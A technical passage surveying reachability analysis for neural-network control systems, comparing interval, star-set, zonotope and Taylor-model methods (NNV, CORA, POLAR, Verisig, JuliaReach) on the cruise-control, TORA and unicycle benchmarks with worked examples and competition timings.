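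The following car would have to speed up to break the safe-distance rule. A constant positive command u shortens the gap by 10.25u and raises the required distance by 6.3u, so the rule fails only if u exceeds about 0.9 m/s². A tool can therefore prove that the rule holds by showing that the network's output never exceeds this value, without tracking which command belongs to which state.

### Boxes for the network, an existing tool for the plant

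Xiang and Johnson (2018), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, described the alternating scheme for networks with general activation functions. They cut the set of network inputs into small boxes and bound the output for each box, one layer at a time. A neuron's weighted sum is smallest when each input with a positive weight is at its lower end and each input with a negative weight is at its upper end. The largest value comes from the opposite ends. Since common activation functions never decrease, applying the function to these two sums gives the range of the neuron's output. (The formula printed in the paper adds the neuron's constant once per input, but it should be added only once.)

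The union of the output ranges is the set U, which goes to an existing reachability tool for the plant, together with the current state set R. In the paper's worked example, the plant is linear and works in discrete time, and the next state set is

A·R + B·U

This sum combines every state in R with every input in U, so it ignores how the input depends on the state, as in the example x' = u from the opening section. Smaller boxes make U tighter but do not restore this dependence.

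Xiang and Johnson only outline the procedure for a continuous plant with a held input. Two years later, Xiang and colleagues worked out the details and used simulations of the network to decide where to use smaller boxes. On a robotic arm, this gave the same result as an earlier method with about 3% of the computation.

Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, attribute the loose sets that such combinations produce to the wrapping effect. But losing the link between state and input is a separate cause, since it loosens the sets even for x' = u, which has only one dimension and so no rotation to cause wrapping. Their method simulates the whole loop from selected starting points instead of passing sets between tools. It covers the points in between with a bound on how fast the result can change. The guarantee depends on that bound, which the method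 estimates locally.

### Star sets

NNV, the tool from Vanderbilt University that cut the pendulum's starting set into 1,400 pieces, replaces the boxes with star sets. A star has a centre c, basis vectors v₁, …, v_m and a list of linear constraints on the coefficients:

{ c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m : Cα ≤ d }

A zonotope is a star whose only constraints are −1 ≤ α_i ≤ 1. Weights and constants in a network layer change the centre and the basis vectors but not the constraints, so this part of the layer is exact and takes little computation.

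The ReLU needs more work if a neuron's input z can have either sign. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, by Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, gives an exact and an approximate method for this case. The exact method splits the star into a part where z ≥ 0, which it leaves unchanged, and a part where z < 0, in which it sets the neuron's value to zero. A network with N neurons can produce up to 2^N stars, though usually far fewer.

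The approximate treatment keeps a single star. It adds a new coefficient β for the neuron's output and three constraints, where l and p are the lowest and highest values of z:

β ≥ 0,  β ≥ z,  β ≤ p(z − l)/(p − l)

These constraints describe the smallest triangle around the bent graph of the ReLU.

For example, if the state is x = α with α between −1 and 1, the controller is u = −max(0, x) and the plant adds u to x, the exact method produces two stars. For α between 0 and 1, the input is −α, so the next state is 0. For α between −1 and 0, the input is 0, so the next state is α. Together, the two stars cover [−1, 0].

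In the approximate method, the next state is α − β, which is at most 0 because β ≥ α and at least −1 because β ≤ (α + 1)/2. The single star therefore gives the exact range here, while simpler shapes do not.

| Treatment of the ReLU | Next state |
|---|---|
| Two stars (exact) | [−1, 0] |
| One star with a triangle | [−1, 0] |
| Zonotope, with a parallelogram around the ReLU | [−1, 0.5] |
| Separate intervals for x and u | [−2, 1] |

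The difference also appears in larger networks. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, tested one safety property on 45 aircraft collision avoidance networks without a plant. They proved it for 29 networks using approximate stars and for two using zonotopes.

### What survives the transfer to the plant

With a linear plant in discrete time, stars can preserve the link between state and input through the whole period. *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (Tran, Cai and colleagues, 2019) explains that this is possible because the state set and the network's output set use the same coefficients α, so the plant step can add them coefficient by coefficient. If the state set has centre c and basis V, and one output star has centre c̃ and basis Ṽ, the next state set has centre Ac + Bc̃ and basis AV + BṼ. It inherits the output star's constraints,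 so each input acts only on the states that produce it.

The exact method keeps all the resulting stars, and their number grows with every period. To prevent this, the approximate method encloses them in one box after each period. The box does not preserve dependencies between state components, for instance that a faster ego car is also further along the road.

For nonlinear plants such as the benchmark's, NNV uses CORA, which works with zonotopes. The 2020 tool paper does not describe how NNV converts a star to a zonotope. A zonotope cannot hold the extra constraints of a star, so the conversion must lose some precision. A single zonotope containing both state and input, with shared factors, could still preserve the linear part of the dependence between them, which two separate zonotopes would lose completely. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling et al., 2021) reports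 that NNV's combination with CORA suffers from lost dependencies, which suggests that NNV converts the state and input separately.

| Method | State–input link during the period | State set at the next sample |
|---|---|---|
| Xiang and Johnson, linear example | dropped | polytope |
| NNV, linear plant, exact | kept | all stars |
| NNV, linear plant, approximate | kept, apart from the triangles' looseness | one box |
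| NNV with CORA, nonlinear plant | lost, according to Schilling and colleagues | enclosure from CORA's zonotopes |

### How CORA encloses the plant's motion

CORA offers several solvers for nonlinear plants. Its basic method divides the control period into integration steps of length δ and does the following in each step.

1. Linearise the plant. The solver picks a point x* near the middle of the states it expects during the step and replaces f(x) by f(x*) + A(x − x*), where A contains the partial derivatives of f at x*.
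2. Bound the remainder. The difference between f and its linear version depends on the second derivatives of f and grows with the square of the distance from x*. The bound must hold for every state the plant can enter during the step, but the solver does not know these states yet. It therefore guesses a set of errors, computes the states reachable with those errors, and checks that the remainder over those states lies inside the guess. If it does not, the solver enlarges the guess and tries again.
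3. Move the zonotope. Under the linear equation, the solver multiplies the centre and all generators by the matrix e^(Aδ) and adds a shift. It then appends new generators to account for the remainder.
4. Cover the time in between. The solver encloses the sets at the start and end of the step in a common zonotope and enlarges it, because trajectories can curve between the two. This zonotope joins the flowpipe.
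5. Start the next step from the set at the end of this one. The list of generators grows, so the solver occasionally replaces many small ones with a box, which causes some wrapping.

Drag is the only nonlinear term in the cruise-control plant, and linearising it about v* leaves a remainder of exactly −0.0001(v − v*)². If the speed stays within 1 m/s of v*, the remainder is at most 0.0001 in size. Even at that size for the full five seconds, it would move a car by only half a millimetre.

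### The integration step is not the control period

The integration step δ is a solver setting, so reducing it doesn't change the system. With a control period of h = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the solver takes ten steps for each evaluation of the network, or 500 steps for 50 evaluations. Because h is part of the system, reducing it would model a different controller, as would evaluating the network at every integration step.

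Reducing the time step δ shrinks some errors but not all. Suppose the lead car is braking at 2 m/s² and its speed is uncertain by ±0.1 m/s. Its speed changes by 2δ during one step, so it differs from the middle value v* by up to 0.1 + δ, and the 0.1 remains however small δ is. The car's position over time also deviates from a straight line between the start and end of the step by up to 2δ²/8.

| Source of error | δ = 0.1 s | δ = 0.01 s | δ towards 0 |
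|---|---|---|---|
| Drag remainder (m/s³) | 0.0000040 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000010 |
| Bending of the path within a step (mm) | 2.5 | 0.025 | 0 |

The bending disappears quickly, and it never accumulates because each step starts from the set at the end of the previous step, not from the enlarged set for the flowpipe. The remainder approaches a positive value that depends on the width of the state set, and only a narrower set, for example from splitting, can lower it further.

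A smaller step δ doesn't tighten a loose bound on the network's output or restore a lost dependency between state and input, because both problems arise at the sampling instant, before the plant solver starts. Very small steps can even make the enclosure larger, since the solver has to simplify the list of generators more often.

If the solver treats U as a set of disturbances instead of appending u to the state as a constant, it may also let the input change during the period, although the real controller holds it fixed. This matters little for the cars because, without drag, a higher command never reduces the ego car's later speed or position. A constant command at the upper end of U is therefore already the worst case.

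### Why the lost link does little harm here

Half of the state does not depend on the network, because the lead car brakes the same way whatever the ego car does. The ego car also responds slowly to commands. If the command is wrong by 1 m/s² for one period, the speed at the next sample is wrong by only 0.009 m/s and the position by 0.3 millimetres. These errors continue to grow, but they can feed back through the network for only 50 periods.

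Losing the link between the controller's output and the car's state enlarges the enclosure by an amount that depends on how strongly the controller reacts. For example, we replace the network with u = −K(v − 30), which reacts only to the ego car's speed, and ignore drag. The speed is initially uncertain by ±0.1 m/s, and in the real loop this uncertainty shrinks. We pass the range of u to the plant separately in every period, as in Xiang and Johnson's scheme, but keep the links between position, speed and acceleration. If the speed started exactly in the middle of its range, about 16 metres of margin would remain after five seconds, and the growing enclosure reduces this margin.

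| Reaction K (m/s² per m/s) | Computed speed uncertainty after 5 s | Margin used up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±0.7 m/s | 2.3 m |
| 1 | ±2.8 m/s | 7.8 m |
| 2 | ±28 m/s | 62 m |

The proof succeeds for the first two controllers and fails for the third, although all three are safe. A wide margin and a nearly linear plant are therefore not enough for a proof if the controller reacts sharply. The real network also takes the distance between the cars as an input. This distance is initially uncertain by 21 metres, so even a weak reaction to it would widen the network's output range from the first sample.

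### Results, then and now

Tran and colleagues included a harder version of the problem in their 2020 paper on NNV, in which the gap started at only 59 to 62 metres and the lead car braked with u = −5. With a linear plant in discrete time, NNV proved safety when the lead car started at 27 m/s or more, and found violations at lower starting speeds. With drag included and the plant in continuous time, it reported violations for all six speed ranges.

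Tran and colleagues call this surprising and attribute it to the drag term, since they had trained the network on the linear model. But at these speeds drag changes a car's acceleration by less than 0.05 m/s², which moves it by less than half a metre in five seconds, and drag on the ego car helps by slowing it down. Drag could be the whole explanation only if the linear model was within half a metre of failing or the network was very sensitive to small changes in its input. Another difference between the two models could be responsible.

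All tools that have recently attempted the current benchmark verify it, and none of them reports having to split the starting set.

| Tool | Competition | Network acts | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| immrax | 2026 | continuously | 0.12 s |
| JuliaReach | 2026 | every 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 2026 | every 0.1 s | 2.9 s |
| CORA | 2026 | every 0.1 s | 3.2 s |
| NNV | 2025 | every 0.1 s | 26.8 s |

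NNV did not enter in 2026, so its time comes from Manzanas Lopez and colleagues. The two competitions used the same hardware, so the times are comparable. CORA and NNV are both written in MATLAB and use CORA's plant solvers, so neither the language nor the plant solver is an obvious reason for the eightfold difference. Part of the difference may come from NNV's star method, which solves many small optimisation problems to find the ranges of the network's neurons. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a third version of NNV, with additions such as graph neural networks and video.

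For this benchmark, immrax used its interval method, and boxes were tight enough. Its assumption of continuous feedback also matters less here than it did for the pendulum. As long as the commands stay below about 0.9 m/s², the ego car keeps a safe distance whether the network updates its command continuously or ten times a second.

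## Cart with a rotating weight (TORA): replacing the network by a polynomial with an error bound

The methods in this section replace the network by a polynomial and bound the difference between the two, which preserves how the command depends on the state. In the cruise-control benchmark, a tool could prove safety without tracking this dependence, as long as the controller did not react too sharply. Researchers tested several of the methods on TORA, a cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside it.

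### Two tasks for the same cart

Besides the cart's position x₁ and velocity x₂ and the angle x₃ of the weight's arm, the state contains the arm's rotation rate x₄. The network sets the arm's acceleration u:

x₁' = x₂,  x₂' = −x₁ + 0.1 sin x₃,  x₃' = x₄,  x₄' = u

The competition sets one task for a ReLU network and another for two networks with smooth activation functions, as Sasaki and colleagues describe.

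| | ReLU task | Smooth task |
|---|---|---|
| Network acts | every 1 s | every 0.5 s |
| Duration | 20 s (20 periods) | 5 s (10 periods) |
| Requirement | all four components stay between −2 and 2 | the cart enters a goal region |
| Width of the starting set in x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 |

*Learning Approximate Forward Reachable Sets Using Separating Kernels* (2020) traces the plant to a 1996 paper by Jankovic and colleagues. The ReLU network learned to keep all four state components within the limits by imitating a predictive controller, which plans ahead using a model of the plant.

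The arm has little influence on the cart. The spring only turns the point (x₁, x₂) around the origin, and the arm can increase the point's distance from the origin by at most 0.1 per second. In the ReLU task this distance starts below 1, so x₁ and x₂ stay within their limits for the first ten seconds whatever the network outputs. In the smooth task, without any force from the arm, the cart would move from the middle of the starting set to (0.21, −0.85) in five seconds, just outside the goal region's edge at x₁ = 0.2.

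All results below concern the continuous plant. With one-second forward Euler steps, the closed loop with the ReLU controller is not stable, according to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*.

### One control period by hand

Suppose the network has just read the state (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) and set u. After a time t within the period, the arm is at

x₄(t) = x₄ + ut
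x₃(t) = x₃ + x₄t + ut²/2

These formulas are exact, and both are polynomials in t, u and the sampled state. The cart's position is

x₁(t) = x₁ cos t + x₂ sin t + 0.1 ∫₀ᵗ sin(t − s) sin(x₃(s)) ds

and x₂(t) has a similar formula. At the end of the period t is a fixed number, so cos t and sin t are fixed numbers too. Only the sine of the arm's angle keeps x₁ from being a polynomial in u and the sampled state.

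We can replace sin z by z − z³/6, with an error of at most |z|⁵/120. If the arm's angle stays between −1 and 1, the resulting error in the force on the cart is at most 0.0008. In one second, this error moves the cart by at most 0.0004.

The plant is therefore easy to handle, and the difficulty is in u, which a network computes. Suppose we find a polynomial q whose value q(x) is always within ε of the network's output. Substituting q(x) for u makes the whole period a polynomial in the sampled state. After a one-second period, the error ε adds an uncertainty of ±ε to x₄ and ±ε/2 to x₃.

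### Taylor models

A Taylor model is a polynomial p together with an interval I, the remainder. It encloses a function f over a domain D if

f(x) ∈ p(x) + I for every x in D

In *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026), Le, McCandless and colleagues require p to have the same derivatives as f at the centre of D, up to the polynomial's degree. Wang and colleagues allow any polynomial, which matters for the ReLU because it has no derivative at zero.

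Taylor models can be added and multiplied like numbers. Let B(p) be an interval that contains all values of p on D. Then

(p₁, I₁) + (p₂, I₂) = (p₁ + p₂, I₁ + I₂)
(p₁, I₁) × (p₂, I₂) = (p₁p₂ − r, I₁·B(p₂) + B(p₁)·I₂ + I₁·I₂ + B(r))

Here r contains the terms of p₁p₂ whose degree exceeds a chosen limit. Removing these terms keeps the polynomials short, but the range of the removed terms has to be added to the remainder.

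For example, let s lie between −1 and 1, and multiply 1 + 0.1s ± 0.01 by s ± 0.02, keeping only linear terms. The product of the polynomials is s + 0.1s², so r = 0.1s², which lies between 0 and 0.1. The other three terms of the remainder add up to ±0.0322. The result is s + [−0.0322, 0.1322], and the discarded square accounts for about 60% of the remainder's width. A higher degree limit would keep the square in the polynomial, but the polynomial would then have more terms.

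### Validated integration

To enclose the plant's motion, a solver rewrites the differential equation x' = f(x) as

x(t) = x(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(x(s)) ds

Picard iteration starts with a rough guess for the function x(t), inserts it on the right-hand side, and uses the result as the next guess. Each round makes the polynomial correct to a higher power of t. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* describes how the solver then finds a remainder:

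1. Guess an interval I₀ and insert p + I₀ on the right-hand side.
2. Subtract p from the result. This leaves a new interval, I₁.
3. If I₁ lies inside I₀, the true solution lies in p + I₀. If not, enlarge I₀ and try again.
4. After a success, repeat the calculation with the smaller interval to tighten the bound.

We can do this for the cart without the arm, where x₁' = x₂ and x₂' = −x₁. Two rounds of Picard iteration give x₁ + x₂t − x₁t²/2 for the position and x₂ − x₁t − x₂t²/2 for the velocity. If x₁ and x₂ start between −1 and 1, inserting these polynomials with a remainder of ±e returns a remainder of at most

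±(t³/6 + et)

With an integration step of 0.1 seconds, a guess of e = 0.0001 returns 0.000177, which is larger, so the check fails. A guess of 0.0002 returns 0.000187, so the check succeeds, and repeating it gives 0.000185.

For a one-second step, the formula returns 1/6 + e, which is larger than e for every guess e. More terms in the polynomial would shrink the 1/6 but not remove the e added to it, so with this simple bound the solver must divide the one-second control period into shorter integration steps.

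### Keeping state and input linked across samples

The opening section kept x and u linked by writing both in terms of the starting state. Taylor models extend this to nonlinear systems. The tool writes the state at each sample as a polynomial in the starting state plus a remainder, then substitutes this into the polynomial that replaces the network, which gives u as a function of the starting state too.

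To see the effect, we replace the network by u = −0.5x₃ − x₄ and look only at the arm, with a control period of one second. The arm's next state is then

x₃ → 0.75x₃ + 0.5x₄,  x₄ → −0.5x₃

In the ReLU task, x₃ and x₄ each start with an uncertainty of ±0.05. The table compares how three methods track the uncertainty in x₃.

| Method | After 1 period | After 2 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃, x₄ and u as independent intervals | ±0.14 | ±0.36 | ±2.4 |
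| u linked to the state, but a new box at every sample | ±0.063 | ±0.059 | ±0.060 |
| Polynomial in the starting state | ±0.063 | ±0.034 | ±0.003 |

The polynomial gives the exact answer. With independent intervals, the enclosure is wider than the whole permitted range after four periods. Linking u to the current state stops the growth, but each new box loses the dependence between x₃ and x₄, so the uncertainty settles near ±0.06 instead of shrinking.

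This controller is linear, so it needs no remainder, but a real network does. The remainder is an ordinary interval with no link to the starting state, and if it grows large, the calculation behaves like the one in the first row of the table. The methods below differ mainly in how they keep the remainder small.

### One polynomial for the whole network

The tool Sherlock treats the network as a black box when choosing the polynomial. Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems Using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, evaluate the network at sample points and fit a polynomial q to the results by regression. A good fit at the samples does not guarantee a good fit between them, so an optimisation solver then computes the error term ε, an upper bound on the largest gap |N(x) − q(x)| over the whole input set.

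The method works only for ReLU networks because the solver needs their piecewise linear form. It also needs samples that cover the input set. According to *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021), this limits such methods to a few input dimensions, although Dutta and colleagues report benchmarks with up to 17 state variables.

ReachNN, which Huang and colleagues published in the same year, handles any network for which they can bound how fast the output changes. It uses Bernstein polynomials. For a function f of one variable between 0 and 1, the Bernstein polynomial of degree d is

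B(x) = Σ f(k/d) · C(d, k) · xᵏ(1 − x)ᵈ⁻ᵏ,  summed over k = 0, …, d

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from d. At every x, this is a weighted average of the function's values at d + 1 equally spaced points. It needs no derivatives, so a kink in f is no obstacle. With several inputs, the points form a grid.

ReachNN has two ways to bound the error. Both use a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that the network's output changes by at most L times the change in its input. For m inputs with widths w₁, …, w_m and degrees d₁, …, d_m, the first bound is

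ε = (L/2) · √(1/d₁ + … + 1/d_m) · (largest width)

On the starting set of the smooth TORA task, a polynomial of degree 1 in each input has an error bound of ε = 0.03L. Reducing the bound to 0.001L would require degree 900 in each of the four inputs.

The second bound cuts the input set into small boxes and compares the network with the polynomial at the centre of each box. It then adds a margin, L times the length of a small box's diagonal, to cover the points in between. This bound is much tighter but takes many evaluations. With a margin of 0.001, the value ReachNN used for TORA, and a network with L = 1, the first control period alone needs 40 × 40 × 60 × 40 boxes, or 3.84 million. A network with L = 2 needs 16 times as many.

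Huang and colleagues tested four networks on the smooth task's starting set and goal. ReachNN took 7,842 seconds to verify the ReLU network, while Sherlock took 33. Of the compared tools, only ReachNN could handle a network with both ReLU and tanh, which it verified in 10,032 seconds. It failed to prove that the system reaches the goal with the sigmoid network or the tanh network.

A large L also makes the error bound useless in long runs. For a pendulum on a cart, Huang and colleagues tried a network whose Lipschitz bound was 874.5, and the error became too large by the tenth period. They trained a second network to imitate the first while keeping L small, which reduced the Lipschitz bound to 14.7 and gave much tighter enclosures.

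The number of coefficients also limits this approach. A polynomial of degree 3 in each input has 256 coefficients for four inputs and about 17 million for twelve.

### The network as a differential equation

Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, avoid approximating the network at all. The sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) satisfies σ' = σ(1 − σ), so a solver for differential equations can compute it. To find σ(z) for a neuron with input z, start a variable g at 1/2 and let it follow

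g' = z·g(1 − g)

for one unit of artificial time. Its final value is σ(z). The tanh works in the same way, with g' = z(1 − g²) and a start at 0.

Each layer of the network becomes a set of such differential equations, and the plant's state stays constant while they are solved. After the last layer, the plant moves for one control period. The result is a hybrid system, meaning one that switches between sets of differential equations, and existing tools can analyse it. The conversion adds no error, so the only error terms are the remainders from validated integration.

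Verisig took 34 and 35 seconds to prove the goal for the two TORA networks on which ReachNN had failed. But it cannot handle ReLUs, and its solver must integrate an equation for every neuron at every sample. Huang and colleagues write in the POLAR paper that the approach does not scale beyond very small systems.

*Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* describes a later version that replaces the sigmoid with a Taylor series and a worst-case error bound, which removes the artificial time. The next step was to pass Taylor models through the whole network.

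### Layer by layer with Taylor models

Passing a Taylor model through a layer takes two operations, computing the weighted sums and applying the activation functions. A weighted sum of polynomials is again a polynomial, so the first is easy. For each activation function, the tool finds the range of the neuron's input, approximates the function on that range by a polynomial with a remainder, and substitutes the input's Taylor model into that polynomial. Each activation function has only one input, so this avoids the many-dimensional grids that ReachNN uses.

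*Verisig 2.0* (2021), by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, replaces sigmoid and tanh networks with polynomials and bounds the error. A quadratic Taylor polynomial for the sigmoid has an error of at most r³/48, where r is half the width of the neuron's input range. This bound is about 0.00002 for r = 0.1, but 0.56 for r = 3, which is useless for a function whose values lie between 0 and 1.

Verisig 2.0 uses two techniques against growing remainders:

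- **Preconditioning** splits a Taylor model into two functions applied one after the other. The inner one holds the dependence on the starting state, and the outer one describes the current set in convenient coordinates. The next calculation can then work with the simpler outer function.
- **Shrink wrapping** moves the remainder into the polynomial. For instance, 0.5s ± 0.01 becomes 0.51s, which covers the same range. Later steps can track the whole set as a polynomial, but a value of s no longer corresponds to one particular starting state.

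On ten benchmarks, Verisig 2.0 was up to 21 times faster than one competing tool and up to 268 times faster than another. It still cannot handle ReLUs, because a Taylor polynomial needs derivatives.

POLAR removes this restriction by using Bernstein polynomials where an activation function has a kink. For smooth functions it can use either type. Its successor, POLAR-Express, inserts the neuron's input into both polynomials and keeps the one with the smaller final remainder. The polynomial that fits the activation function better does not always give the smaller remainder, because the input's own remainder also passes through the polynomial, and larger coefficients magnify it. In an example by Wang and colleagues, the better-fitting polynomial has a final remainder of about ±0.047, and the other has ±0.025.

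For the ReLU, POLAR uses the fact that a Bernstein polynomial never lies below a convex function. If the neuron's input ranges from a to b with a < 0 < b, the gap between the polynomial p and the ReLU is largest at the kink, where it equals p(0). Moving p down by half of this gives the Taylor model

p(x) − p(0)/2 ± p(0)/2

If the input cannot change sign, the ReLU is either x or 0 on the whole range, and no remainder is necessary.

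On the range from −1 to 1, the remainder is ±0.25 for degree 1, ±0.125 for degree 2, ±0.094 for degree 4 and ±0.049 for degree 16. The degree 1 version is the parallelogram that zonotope methods put around the ReLU. Halving the error by raising the degree takes about four times the degree. Narrowing the input range is more effective, since halving its width halves the error at the same degree.

### Symbolic remainders

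Taylor models can still suffer from the wrapping effect, because each layer's weights mix the remainders of the previous layer. Suppose two neurons have outputs y₁ and y₂, each with a remainder of ±e, and the next two layers both compute the sum and the difference of their two inputs, without activation functions. Interval arithmetic gives remainders of ±2e after the first of these layers and ±4e after the second. But the second layer's outputs are 2y₁ and 2y₂, so their remainders should be only ±2e.

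POLAR avoids this loss by storing the original interval and the matrix that acts on it. It multiplies the matrices at each layer and turns the result into an interval only at the end. In a real network, it does this for the linear part of each activation polynomial. The higher powers still need interval arithmetic, so some wrapping remains. The computing time for the remainders also grows quadratically with the number of layers instead of linearly.

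### The comparison of 2023

In 2023, Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with six other tools. For TORA, they used four networks, each with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, and kept the smooth task's starting set, goal and control period. The table gives the times in seconds for the tools that verified at least two of the networks. Both RINO, which expands the solution as a series in time, and Verisig 2.0 require differentiable activation functions.

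| Activation functions | POLAR-Express, one thread | Verisig 2.0 | CORA | JuliaReach | RINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.10 | not applicable | 8.6 | 19.6 | not applicable |
| ReLU, tanh at the output | 0.10 | not applicable | 5.1 | 19.6 | not applicable |
| sigmoid | 0.75 | 24.3 | 2.7 | 19.5 | 0.6 |
| tanh | 0.75 | 18.8 | 3.7 | 20.4 | 0.5 |

NNV returned "unknown" for all four networks. The result was the same when α,β-CROWN, a tool for verifying networks alone, computed the network output ranges and Flow*, a Taylor model solver, handled the plant. Both methods pass only an output range from the network to the plant.

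JuliaReach's times are nearly constant because Wang and colleagues timed its first run, in which memory allocation took the largest share of the time. The times normally reported for JuliaReach come from a second run, after a warm-up, so its competition times are not directly comparable with these.

POLAR-Express was the only tool in the comparison to reach a verdict on every benchmark. On a quadrotor with 12 state variables, it took about 530 seconds with 12 threads, and no other tool produced a proof. CORA's enclosure for the quadrotor did not contain simulated trajectories, and Wang and colleagues report this as a soundness problem in the version they tested. On another benchmark, which used a ReLU network, POLAR-Express's new treatment of the ReLU kink reduced the time to 1.8 seconds, from 7.1 seconds for POLAR.

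### The 2026 results

Neither POLAR-Express nor Verisig 2.0 took part in the 2026 competition. Three tools verified all the TORA instances with the control input held constant between samples.

| Tool | ReLU task | Subsets of the starting set | Smooth task, sigmoid | Smooth task, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 9.0 s | not divided, as far as reported | 4.7 s | 2.4 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 2.9 s | 12 | 7.1 s | 5.9 s |
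| JuliaReach | 66 s | 240 | 0.15 s | 0.12 s |

JuliaReach had needed 232 seconds for the ReLU task in 2025, before its developers rewrote its Taylor model libraries.

CROWN-Reach builds on the same network verifier and plant solver as the combination that failed in 2023. Its developers write that it combines the network's linear bounds symbolically with the plant's Taylor models, which preserves the link between state and input. However, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability* states that POLAR and CROWN-Reach typically turn Taylor models into intervals before they bound the network, and so lose dependencies. Both descriptions of CROWN-Reach can be correct if it uses a box only to find the linear bounds and then applies these bounds to the Taylor model. The criticism fits POLAR poorly, since its published algorithm carries polynomials in the starting state through every layer.

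### Why the ReLU task takes more work

JuliaReach took about 500 times as long on the ReLU task as it did with either smooth network. The two tasks differ in activation function, control period, duration and size of the starting set, so we have to separate the effects of these differences on the running time.

The kink in the ReLU function is not enough by itself to make TORA hard. In the 2023 comparison, which changed only the network, every tool in the table that could handle the ReLU networks verified them. POLAR-Express was faster with ReLUs than with sigmoids, JuliaReach took about the same time, and CORA was slower. The 2026 results may contain a second example. The CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach developers label one of the two "smooth" controllers ReLU/tanh, although the benchmark's description gives it sigmoid hidden layers. If the label is correct, JuliaReach verified a network with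 kinks in about 0.1 seconds without dividing the starting set.

A kink matters if it lies inside a neuron's input range. The next table gives the error of a linear approximation for a single neuron whose kink is in the middle of that range.

| Half-width of the input range | ReLU with a kink inside | ReLU without one | Sigmoid, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.25 | 0 | ±0.05 |
| 0.1 | ±0.025 | 0 | ±0.0005 |
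| 0.01 | ±0.0025 | 0 | ±0.000005 |

On a small enough set, most ReLUs have inputs that don't change sign, so the network is close to linear or exactly linear. Huang and colleagues saw this with ReachNN on a square with sides of 0.2, where the polynomial's error at sampled points was on the order of 10⁻¹² for a ReLU network and 10⁻⁴ for a sigmoid and a tanh network. On a larger set, more ReLUs have inputs that change sign, and each such ReLU adds a comparatively large error.

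**The control period and the duration.** A longer control period increases the effect of each network error but means fewer samples. An error ε in u changes x₄ by ε and x₃ by ε/2 after one second, but by only ε/2 and ε/8 after half a second. To compare the two effects, we use the linear stand-in for the arm and treat x₃, x₄ and u as independent intervals. The table gives the approximate factor by which the enclosure grows.

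| | Input held for 0.5 s | Input held for 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 240 | 110 |
| 20 s | 3.6 billion | 160 million |

For the same duration, the longer hold reduces the growth. Extending the duration from 5 to 20 seconds increases the growth by a factor of more than a million. No current tool is as crude as this, but any tool that loses part of the link at each sample is more sensitive to the duration than to the hold. JuliaReach is one example. Schilling and colleagues point out that converting between Taylor models and zonotopes loses dependencies in every control period.

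The ReLU task's starting set is three to five times as wide in each direction as the smooth task's, and has about 400 times the volume. JuliaReach's developers cut it into 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 pieces. Each piece measures 0.025 × 0.025 × 0.033 × 0.02, which is close to the size of the smooth task's entire starting set, 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.03 × 0.02.

The computing times are consistent with this. JuliaReach took 0.014 seconds per piece and control period on the ReLU task, about the same as the 0.012 to 0.015 seconds per period on the smooth networks. Its total time was longer on the ReLU task because that task had 240 pieces and twice as many periods. CORA, which needed no division, took 0.45 seconds per period on the ReLU network and 0.47 on the sigmoid one, so the number of periods alone can explain why its ReLU proof took longer.

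JuliaReach most likely needs 240 pieces because the wide starting set puts many kinks inside the neurons' input ranges, and the resulting errors can grow over 20 periods. CROWN-Reach needs only 12 pieces, and it divides only the cart's position and velocity, not the arm's angle and rate. However, the two tasks also use different networks, and the published results do not rule out that the ReLU network is inherently harder to bound. Analyzing the ReLU network for the full 20 seconds from a starting set as small as the smooth task's would show how much of the difficulty comes from the width.

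## Unicycle robot: sets that rotate and bend, and the shapes used to hold them

A unicycle robot moves in the direction it faces, so uncertainty about its speed or heading spreads its possible positions along lines that change direction as the robot turns. Axis-aligned boxes fit such sets badly, so the shape of the enclosure matters more here than it did for the cart.

### The benchmark

The state consists of the position (x₁, x₂), the heading x₃ and the speed x₄:

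x₁' = x₄ cos x₃,  x₂' = x₄ sin x₃,  x₃' = u₂,  x₄' = u₁ + w

Here w is a disturbance between −0.0001 and 0.0001. A network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, trained to imitate a predictive controller, sets u₁ and u₂ every 0.2 seconds. The robot has ten seconds, or 50 control periods, to get from the starting set to the goal.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9.5 to 9.55 | −4.5 to −4.45 | 2.1 to 2.11 | 1.5 to 1.51 |
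| Goal | −0.6 to 0.6 | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.06 to 0.06 | −0.3 to 0.3 |

If we read the lengths as metres, the robot must travel more than ten metres, change its heading by about 120 degrees and nearly stop. In simulations by JuliaReach's developers, it enters the goal only at the last moment. The enclosure therefore has to be tight at the end, when its errors have had the most time to grow.

Sasaki and colleagues report that three tools verified the benchmark in 2026 with the control input held constant between samples. JuliaReach took 7.1 seconds, CORA 8.0 and CROWN-Reach 10.5. JuliaReach's developers split the starting set into 21 boxes by dividing x₁ into three intervals and the heading into seven. They also evaluated the final set at exactly t = 10, because a set for the whole last time interval would include states from before the robot reached the goal.

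JuliaReach's proof treats w as an unknown constant, so it doesn't cover a disturbance that varies over time. This probably makes little difference, because without feedback w can change the speed by at most 0.001 m/s and the position by at most 5 millimetres in ten seconds.

### The wrapping effect

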